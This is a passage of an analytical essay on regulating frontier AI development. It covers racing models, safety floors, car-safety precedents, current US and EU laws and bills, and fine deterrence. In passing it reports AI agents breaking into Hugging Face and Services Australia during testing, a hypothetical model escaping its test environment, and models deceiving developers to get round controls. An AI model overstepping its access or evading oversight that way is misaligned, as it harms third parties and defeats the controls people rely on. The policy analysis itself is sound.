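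### How far to trust these figures

Gan calls his inputs illustrative. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put exactly half their computing power into capability research. The 8.3 percent hurdle follows from these choices, and nobody has observed a real developer applying it.

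He repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, another group of forecasters' estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The racing developer's hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The best common limit cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier calculation. The contest for the prize now explains 44 percent of the difference on average, and developers' failure to count the danger to each other explains the rest.

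If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, competition is not needed to explain why developers go so fast. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophic outcomes. He argues that the chance during a rapid takeoff should be higher than a general estimate, but readers who put it below about 11.8 percent have less reason to accept his explanation of the race.

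The model includes only the developers' payoffs, so the common limit of 0.06 percent is the best one for them and isn't an estimate of what the law should require. Including outsiders' lives would justify more caution, and including what customers lose by waiting would justify less. Gan also notes that developers in his model can't change speed when they see who is ahead, that computing power keeps growing at a fixed rate whatever they do, and that safety research doesn't speed up as total computing power grows.

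In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh do let two firms react to each other, and their results are more favourable to a floor that speeds up safety research. In their model, the safe level of capability rises over time, and disasters become more likely the further the firms go beyond it. In one equilibrium, the leading firm goes a certain distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either the safe level or its rival catches up. Faster progress in safety makes this behaviour easier to sustain, probably in part because the leader has a shorter wait.

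But Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms might still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can develop their technology. More safety research could therefore help developers agree to slow down, but it wouldn't guarantee that they would.

### A floor on the wrong company

A floor can also make AI less safe if it applies to the wrong company. Suppose Northgate sells access to its model N4 to Clearwell, an invented firm that builds it into an assistant for clinics. Both companies can work on the assistant's safety, and they share the revenue. A law that requires only Clearwell to meet a minimum safety level may lead Northgate to do less safety work, because it knows that Clearwell must make up the difference.

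Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this situation in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A general developer first brings a model to some level of safety, and a specialist then decides whether to improve it further. Customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, so sharing the work is cheaper than having one company do it all.

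The table applies their formulas to the simplest case, in which the companies have equal costs and split the revenue equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Legal minimum | Safety of Northgate's model | Safety of the finished product | Northgate's profit | Clearwell's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for Clearwell only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for Clearwell only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
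| 0.5 for Northgate and 1 for Clearwell | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. If the law requires Clearwell alone to reach 0.38, Northgate stops doing safety work, Clearwell does just enough to comply, and the product ends up 24 percent less safe than it would be with no law. A minimum of 0.49 reduces safety less but takes away nearly all of Clearwell's profit.

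Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the specialist will backfire in this way however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some. The danger comes from minimums somewhat below the level the companies would have reached anyway. Requiring more than that can't make the product less safe, though a very high requirement might lead one company to abandon it.

Setting minimum safety requirements for both companies can double the product's safety and raise both companies' profits. Without them, each company wants the other to do more but can't trust it to follow through, and the law makes their promises credible. This depends on customers paying for the extra safety, so it applies better to an assistant that gives patients wrong doses than to a model that helps a stranger make a weapon.

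*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a supply chain and finds that competition between the businesses that use an AI model generally increases investment in its safety. These businesses bear some of the costs when a model is unsafe, and its developer can charge them more for a safer one. Subsidies would raise both safety investment and profits, but the government would have to pay for them. The paper doesn't show that competition between frontier developers makes people outside the supply chain safer.

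For those risks, the lesson from Laufer and colleagues is that a floor should apply to the frontier developer as well as to the companies that use its models. Clearwell can stop its assistant from recommending a dangerous dose, but it can't stop N4 from breaking out of Northgate's test environment before the assistant is built.

### When penalties do harm

A rule can be aimed at the right company and still do more harm than good if skipping precautions is only slightly dangerous. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) work out when this happens. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. Those that skip precautions go faster but risk losing everything they have gained in a setback. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

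Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If both developers skip them, they finish in two-thirds of the time. This is better for the pair as long as the chance of a setback is below about 33 percent, because 1.5 times a 67 percent chance of success is about 1. But a developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them wins the whole prize. This incentive is strong enough that developers that skip precautions come to dominate unless the chance of a setback is above about 78 percent.

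| Chance of a setback | What is better for the developers as a group | What they end up doing | Effect of requiring precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skipping precautions | Reduces their total gains |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skipping precautions | Increases their total gains |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Taking precautions | None |

Han and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that regulation always helps. With more than two developers, however, regulation helps under a wider range of conditions, and no conditions remain in which developers are careful without a rule. A larger field is more likely to contain at least one developer that skips precautions and wins.

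The result also changes if the race is long and developers earn most of their money from products they sell along the way. Careful developers then do well without a rule. If the risk is low, developers may be more careful than is best for the group, and closer monitoring would make this worse.

All these thresholds measure what is good for the developers. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks that hurt every developer in the race, but the strongest reason for a floor is the danger to people outside the race. If each setback also costs outsiders nine times the value of the prize, taking precautions is better overall once the chance of a setback is above about 3 percent, instead of 33 percent. A floor that seems like over-regulation to developers may therefore be justified because it protects everyone else.

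A second paper by the same group, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), compares penalties with rewards. In its model, careful developers can give up some of their own speed to slow down a careless rival or speed up a careful one. Slowing down careless rivals works well in the middle range of risk, even if the careful developer loses as much speed as the rival. If the penalty is strong enough to stop careless developers completely, precautions prevail throughout that range.

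But at low levels of risk, a strong penalty that costs little to impose stops developers from taking risks that would have benefited the group. Rewards avoid this problem, but at middle levels of risk they are usually weaker than penalties. They work better only when a reward costs a lot but adds much more speed than it costs. Han and colleagues recommend rewards while the level of risk is unclear and penalties once it is known to be high, as with new aircraft and medicines.

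That advice makes less sense when the possible harm is irreversible. Regulators who wait until they know that a model can cause a catastrophe may not find out until one happens. The advice is more useful for ordinary risks, where a mistaken penalty could delay a good product and failing to impose a needed one would do limited damage.

In this second paper, developers penalize each other. A government can punish a careless developer without slowing down the careful ones, which should reduce the downside of penalties. But it can also punish the wrong developer, which never happens in the model.

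### What happened with cars

The idea that people offset safety improvements by taking more risk is much older than AI. In the late 1960s the American government began to require car safety features such as seat belts and collapsible steering columns. In "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced total road deaths. He argued that people inside cars were more likely to survive a crash, but more pedestrians died because drivers were less careful.

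If Peltzman was right, the car safety standards moved danger from people who chose to drive to people who didn't. A safety floor for AI could do something similar if developers responded to safer models by releasing them sooner or giving them access to more computers.

Later estimates are much more favourable to the standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that writes them, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The agency also credits them with preventing 49 million non-fatal injuries, according to Collision Repair's *Half-Century Study*.

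These figures don't settle the argument with Peltzman. NHTSA has an interest in showing that its own rules work. Its estimates also rely heavily on how well each safety feature protects people in real crashes. Because they start from the crashes, they would miss some of the harm if safer cars made drivers careless enough to crash more often.

Deaths per mile driven fell by nearly four-fifths in the United States between 1968 and 2019. Better roads, stricter drink-driving laws and improved medical care explain part of the fall, but such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the view that drivers cancel out every safety improvement by taking more risks.

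Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) tested Peltzman's idea more directly by studying American states that introduced mandatory seat belt laws at different times. The laws reduced deaths among people in cars, and Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence that they led to more deaths among other road users. Any offsetting behaviour in this case was too small to cancel the benefit.

Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. AI developers in a close race are more like these drivers than like commuters, who don't usually win anything by arriving first. We should therefore expect AI developers to offset more of any safety gain by taking risks than the general public would, though nobody has measured how much.

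### Which kind of floor the models support

The floor in the two-team example is a performance floor, because it applies to the winner's actual chance of avoiding a disaster. A performance floor is harder to offset than an effort floor. If Northgate trains its next model faster and that makes the model more dangerous, it has to do more safety work to meet the same standard. Under an effort floor, it could devote the required share of computing power to safety and then train as fast as it liked.

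Gan's figures show how a performance floor would also limit pace. Suppose the law allowed no more than a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over the takeoff period. If developers kept spending 5 percent of their computing power on safety, they would have to cut capability research from 50 percent to 5 percent to comply. They could go faster if they did more safety research. Under a fixed pace limit, extra safety research would earn them no extra speed. (The 40 percent limit is for illustration, and hardly anyone would call it acceptable.)

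The models therefore support a performance floor that applies to every frontier developer and is stricter than the least careful one would choose. But they assume that regulators can measure the danger. Until tests can do that, an effort floor combined with a pace limit would be easier to enforce and would stop developers from responding to the safety requirement by racing faster. Governments already regulate driving this way, by requiring working brakes and setting speed limits.

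An effort floor without a pace limit has weaker support, but it would probably still do some good. In Gan's model, developers cancel at most about a third of the gain from better safety research, and drivers seem to have cancelled less than that. Some required precautions are also hard to offset. If the law makes Northgate isolate its test environment properly, N4 is less likely to break into a stranger's network during a test, even if Northgate uses the time it saves elsewhere to start training N5 a month early.

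## What do present laws and bills require?

In the racing models, the most useful kind of rule sets a level of safety that every developer must reach, regardless of its own plans. As of early December 2026, no American law on frontier AI sets such a level. European Union law comes closer, and some bills in Congress would go further than EU law.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | Kind of rule | Who checks | Date |
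|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Test models, reduce their risks, secure them, report serious incidents | Effort floor, with a regulator that can demand a model's withdrawal | The European Commission's AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Disclosure duty | The state attorney general | January 2026 |
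| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Organisations that audit AI | Meet standards and join a state register | None for developers | State agencies | Signed September 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | Disclosure duty | An office in the state's financial regulator | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Undergo independent audits | Effort floor, as far as the audit goes | Independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |

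### Europe's duty to reduce risk

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the Union. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

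The Act doesn't specify how long testing must last or how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in some of the detail. A company that signs its safety and security chapter sets out in advance which levels of risk it would accept, then tests each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it must send the Commission a report explaining why. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators.

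The company therefore still decides how much risk is acceptable, but a regulator can object to its decision. Suppose Northgate's tests show that N4 gives usable help with a biological weapon in one attempt out of fifty, and Northgate calls that acceptable. The AI Office can demand the evidence and test N4 itself. If it has serious concerns, the Commission can require Northgate to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and can fine it for refusing.

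Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. How close the Act comes to setting a minimum standard for safety performance depends on how often the European Commission is willing to overrule a developer's judgment about its own model.

### State laws that enforce the developer's own plan

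California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and responding to catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law does not set the level of risk that a framework may allow.

Northgate could write a framework that commits it not to release any model that gives usable help with a weapon in more than one attempt in 1,000. Or it could write one that commits senior managers to weighing each model's risks against its benefits. If N4 helps in one attempt in 50, releasing it breaks the law under the first framework but is legal under the second, as long as the managers have weighed its risks and benefits. The law therefore places the tightest limits on developers that make the clearest commitments. Northgate could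 also weaken the first framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers' safety frameworks contain exceptions, including ones that let OpenAI and Anthropic take less care when their rivals do. A state that enforces these frameworks therefore also allows developers to use the exceptions.

SB 53 improves on a voluntary commitment, although each company still chooses how much to promise. The attorney general can sue a developer that ignores its published plan or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

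California's duty to report incidents also has a gap. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Services Australia injured nobody, and a developer could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026, notes that the draft would count incidents that caused no death, injury, loss of property or other actual harm.

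New York's RAISE Act follows the same design, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Legislators in both states voted for something like a performance floor before the states adopted a disclosure duty instead. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. California's SB 1047 would have required reasonable safeguards and outside audits, and would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year.

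### Who audits the auditors

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits from 2028. An audit can catch a developer that lies about its tests. But, as with the White House Accord, an audit makes models safer than the developer intended only if someone else sets the standard.

Two California laws from September 2026 prepare for independent safety audits but do not yet require frontier developers to undergo them. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems for safety, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

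Those standards matter because the auditor usually works for the company it judges. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, points to this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If an auditor fails N4, Northgate may switch to one that would have passed it. A register helps if the state can remove auditors that are too lenient, but it won't do much if nobody checks their work.

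On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that would add mandatory minimum safety requirements to California's system. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy a model. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down.

California could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, by capping the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. This pace limit resembles the rule that reduced danger most in Gan's model, but Gan's rule applies to all capability research. If California capped only the research that AI does by itself, a company could keep more people involved and continue as fast as they could work.

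The plan described in Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* is not yet law. Wiblin, a podcast host, says the legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin thinks California can act faster than Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree.

### What Washington already reviews

The federal government already tests new models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of this work. According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026 and had reported more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

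In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to their models. Roll Call describes the reviews under the order as voluntary. A developer can refuse a review without violating the order, and a bad result does not automatically stop a release. A month earlier, while the order was under discussion, Emma Hatheway argued that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

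CAISI also has a weak legal basis. The executive branch created it, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A president who lost interest in testing could close it or give it other work. A bill from August would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own, and let it ask developers how much of their work is not reviewed by a human. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, taking part in the evaluations would still be voluntary.

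The review does not bind developers, but the government can stop a model under American export-control law, which is designed to keep technology out of foreign hands. On 12 June, Anthropic cut off access to two of its models because of export-control restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

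Export-control law doesn't set a safety floor, because it has no standard of model safety that a developer could read in advance and build towards. Developers will probably be careful when they think the government is watching, but they won't know how much safety it requires of them or their competitors. A floor helps competing developers because each knows what its rivals must do, and they can't learn that from decisions the government makes about one company at a time.

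### Three bills with different kinds of rule

Three bills in Congress would give the government clearer powers. Hashim and colleagues compare the latest versions, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in what they would require of developers when there is no emergency.

| Bill and main sponsors | Kind of rule | Who tests the model | What happens to N4 |
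|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Performance floor, with power to set a pace limit | Government evaluators inside the company | It must meet the government's safety standards before release |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Licence for each advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Northgate needs approval before releasing it |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Disclosure duty and compulsory audits | Independent organisations with a government licence | Northgate may release it unless the government intervenes |

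Licensing works as a performance floor only if the regulator refuses models that are too dangerous. If it approves every model with complete paperwork, Northgate gets its licence for N4 by reporting the biological weapon figure, whatever that figure is. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would have to write down the standard, which would make it easier for outsiders to see when a regulator has approved a model that doesn't meet it.

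The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three to address pace directly. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The wording that has companies specify their own limits deserves attention as the bill develops, because if Northgate may propose a tenfold increase every year and CAISI has no basis for refusing, the pace limit will have the same weakness as a safety framework under SB 53.

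It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI was careless. The sponsors' press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.)

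Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the weakest everyday requirements, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. She introduced it in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not signed on to her revised version. Like SB 53, it covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. It adds duties in two steps as a developer's AI spending over the previous 36 months rises, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Politico and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) report that independent organisations would audit large developers' practices, and that Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

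Its strongest provision is an emergency power. The July version let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Disobeying could bring civil or criminal penalties. But a power to stop a dangerous model does not require every developer to take basic precautions. If N4 makes a biological attack somewhat more likely at some unknown time in the next five years, Northgate's lawyers will argue that the risk is not imminent. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower still, since the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

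### Other proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or slowdown after certain incidents. The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

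Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. This kind of accident did most to persuade legislators to write such a bill, but the bill would probably not have covered the breach. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were being tested at the time, and one of the models was unreleased.

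In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. As of mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who should test the models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care could become an effort floor or a performance floor, depending on how courts and regulators defined enough care.

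A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would do more than set a minimum. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a more cautious bill, would start with a federal testing programme meant to give Congress the evidence for later rules.

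### Federal floors and state floors

Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states would remain free to pass stricter laws. A federal law can set a minimum for state laws without setting a minimum for how safe a model must be. For example, Congress could require every developer to publish a one-page safety plan and let the states demand more.

Supporters of regulation have disagreed all year about whether federal law should override state laws. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of ARI complained that it turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, 2026). The FRONTIER Act of July limited the override to risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision of 19 November would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal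 law does.

In the November elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and they take control in January. President Trump can still veto their bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted for it.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of it would take effect only 18 months after becoming law, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. If Trump signed it in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might begin as early as the summer of 2027. Many informed people expect it later or not at all, but at the present rate a developer could release several generations of models while the regulator was still writing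 its standards.

### When a fine deters cheating

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is larger than the gain from cheating. If *F* is the fine, *p* the chance of detection and *G* the gain, the fine deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

The EU AI Act allows a fine of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, which such a developer takes in about every ten minutes. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

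A developer gains more from cheating when the race is close. In the earlier example, moving ten researchers from safety to capabilities was worth $100 million to a developer with a two-year lead and $1 billion to one in a close race. Suppose the law requires the researchers' safety work and the developer secretly moves them anyway. The table shows the minimum chance of detection at which the largest possible fine would make this unprofitable.

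| Largest fine | Detection needed with a long lead (gain of $100 million) | Detection needed in a close race (gain of $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: $1.5 billion | 7% | 67% |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed), for defying an emergency order for 30 days: $600 million | 17% | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation: $3 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
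| SB 53: $1 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

Catching every cheat would not make California's fine large enough to deter even the developer with a long lead. The state could try to count many separate violations, but it would need more than 100 to cancel a gain of $100 million. The Kill Switch Act's fines seem more effective than they do in the table, because a developer can hardly hide that it has left a model running after an order to shut it down. But a developer would still profit from defying the order for 30 days if those days were worth $1 billion.

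The European figure is a maximum, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted when it sets a fine. If the usual fine were a tenth of the maximum, the regulator would have to catch two-thirds of the developers that cheat just to deter the developer with a long lead. Because the fine is tied to turnover, it also deters a small challenger less. A developer with a turnover of $1 billion faces a maximum fine of $30 million, although winning the race might be worth as much to it as to a company 50 times its size.

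Developers risk more than fines. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, according to Wiblin, and a company publicly found to have faked its safety tests would lose customers and staff. Crowell & Moring also mention reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. A company can budget for a fine, but a chief executive sentenced to prison would have to serve the sentence personally.

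Raising the chance of detection can deter cheating as much as raising the fine. If the Commission relied on developers' own reports and caught one cheat in ten, a $1.5 billion fine would deter only gains below $150 million. If evaluators inside the company caught nine in ten, the same fine would deter gains of up to $1.35 billion, enough to prevent cheating in the close race. This is the best argument for the embedded evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, though they would have to stay long enough to learn where a company might hide things, and remain independent after months of working alongside its staff.

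Good detection is even more valuable if the regulator can also withdraw an illegally released model. If it does so before the model has earned anything, a developer that is caught pays the fine and loses the gain. Cheating is then unprofitable when the expected fine, *p* × *F*, exceeds the expected gain, (1 − *p*) × *G*. With a gain of $1 billion and a 90 percent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed only about $111 million, instead of $1.1 billion. If the regulator catches just one cheat in ten, withdrawal hardly helps, because the fine needed to deter cheating only falls from more than $10 billion to more than $9 billion.

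## Do rivals beyond the law's reach defeat it?

US regulators can fine and inspect a developer in California, but they have little power over one in Hangzhou. Suppose Congress makes Northgate spend three more months on the safety of N4. A foreign rival that was two months behind releases first, with weaker safeguards than N4 would have had without the law. Customers move to the rival, and Northgate has to rush its next model to catch up. The law may therefore have put everyone else in more danger, even though it made Northgate more careful.

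Safety requirements could drive AI developers abroad, a form of the leakage familiar from carbon taxes, where taxing steelmakers in one country may close mills there and open dirtier ones elsewhere. But a developer that moved would still need huge data centres full of chips whose export the American government controls. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A developer that moved its headquarters to escape American law would presumably lose that exemption. The more serious possibility is that developers stay and lose to foreign rivals.

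President Trump has often made this objection. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

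*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the objection, arguing that it rests on the assumptions that a lead lasts, that regulation slows the leader down, and that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure. The second assumption is the easiest to quantify.

### Months lost and months of lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates partly measure the same gap.

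Testing costs little compared with training. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimated that a high-quality set of tests before release would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the $191 million that Google's Gemini reportedly cost to train. Wilson worked for a group that campaigned for AI regulation, and she accepted that her estimate was rough. It also looks low now, since one tester wanted unpublished software flaws for a harder hacking test, and five of them would cost more than $235,000. But even at ten times her figure, testing would cost 1.2 percent as much as training.

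The computing power needed for monitoring could be a larger burden. OpenAI's newer monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A developer that monitored everything with a fixed supply of computing power would have about 17 percent less for everything else. It would lose two months of progress a year if progress rose in proportion to computing power. The loss is probably smaller, because doubling computing power doesn't usually double progress. OpenAI already does this monitoring, so a law requiring it would not use any more of OpenAI's computing power.

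The best guides to how long safety work takes are the six months that testers had with GPT-4 and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. The table compares delays like these with a lead of four or seven months, assuming that the foreign rival doesn't change its pace.

| What the law requires | Time the leader loses | What remains of a 4-month lead | What remains of a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
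| Tests that run alongside other work | None | 4 months | 7 months |
| A six-week wait before each release | 1.5 months | 2.5 months | 5.5 months |
| A six-month wait before each release | 6 months | None: the rival is 2 months ahead | 1 month |
| Progress at half speed | 6 months every year | None after 8 months | None after 14 months |

Delays before release don't accumulate if the developer trains its next model in the meantime. Each release comes six weeks later than it otherwise would, and the lead stays at 2.5 or 5.5 months. But if Northgate releases two models a year and can't start the next until it has tested the last, it loses three months a year, and the lead disappears in 16 to 28 months. Legislators can prevent much of this lost time by letting developers continue other work during the tests.

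A wait before release also delays customers more than it delays the developer. Northgate can use N4 to help write the code for N5 while outsiders test N4. Wilson points out that security agencies can arrange to use a model before the public does, so tests before release need not weaken the armed forces. A law that applies to a developer's own use of its models loses this advantage. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, which is a good reason to apply the law that early.

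The assumption that the rival keeps to its own pace is also too pessimistic. Developers that are behind learn from the leader's published research and by training on its models' answers, so they have less to copy if the leader slows down. In Gan's model, two developers slowed down when the third did, but by much less.

### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly for the sake of safety. Rendall and colleagues report that he thought a country with a "healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it to get safety right at a critical time. They doubt that the US government would do so, because the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

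Competition creates a further difficulty for Aschenbrenner's plan. Suppose Northgate is one month ahead of another American developer and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. It can spend at most a month on extra safety work before its American rival overtakes it. If a law makes both American developers wait, they can spend five months on that work and still be ahead of China. Because no American developer can use the national lead alone, his argument for having a lead is also an argument for a domestic safety floor, as long as the floor takes less time than the lead provides.

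The two-team race from earlier, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, illustrates a requirement that slows the leader more. Armstrong and colleagues' model can represent a law that binds only one team, though they did not study one. The follower wins whenever it can set its safety level 0.2 below the leader's legal minimum and still prefer winning to losing.

| Legal minimum | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
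|---|---|---|---|
| None | The leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 for the leader only | The follower | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| 0.8 for the leader only | The follower | Just under 0.6 | About 40% |
| 0.8 for both | The leader | Nearly 1 | Nearly 0% |

As critics fear, a weak safety minimum that binds only the leader makes it lose the race and raises the chance of disaster. A strict minimum also makes the leader lose, but it makes everyone safer because the follower no longer has to cut its own safety as much to win. The break-even point is a minimum of 0.6. The strict rule reduces the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.3, so Americans could reasonably object to it while Australians welcomed it.

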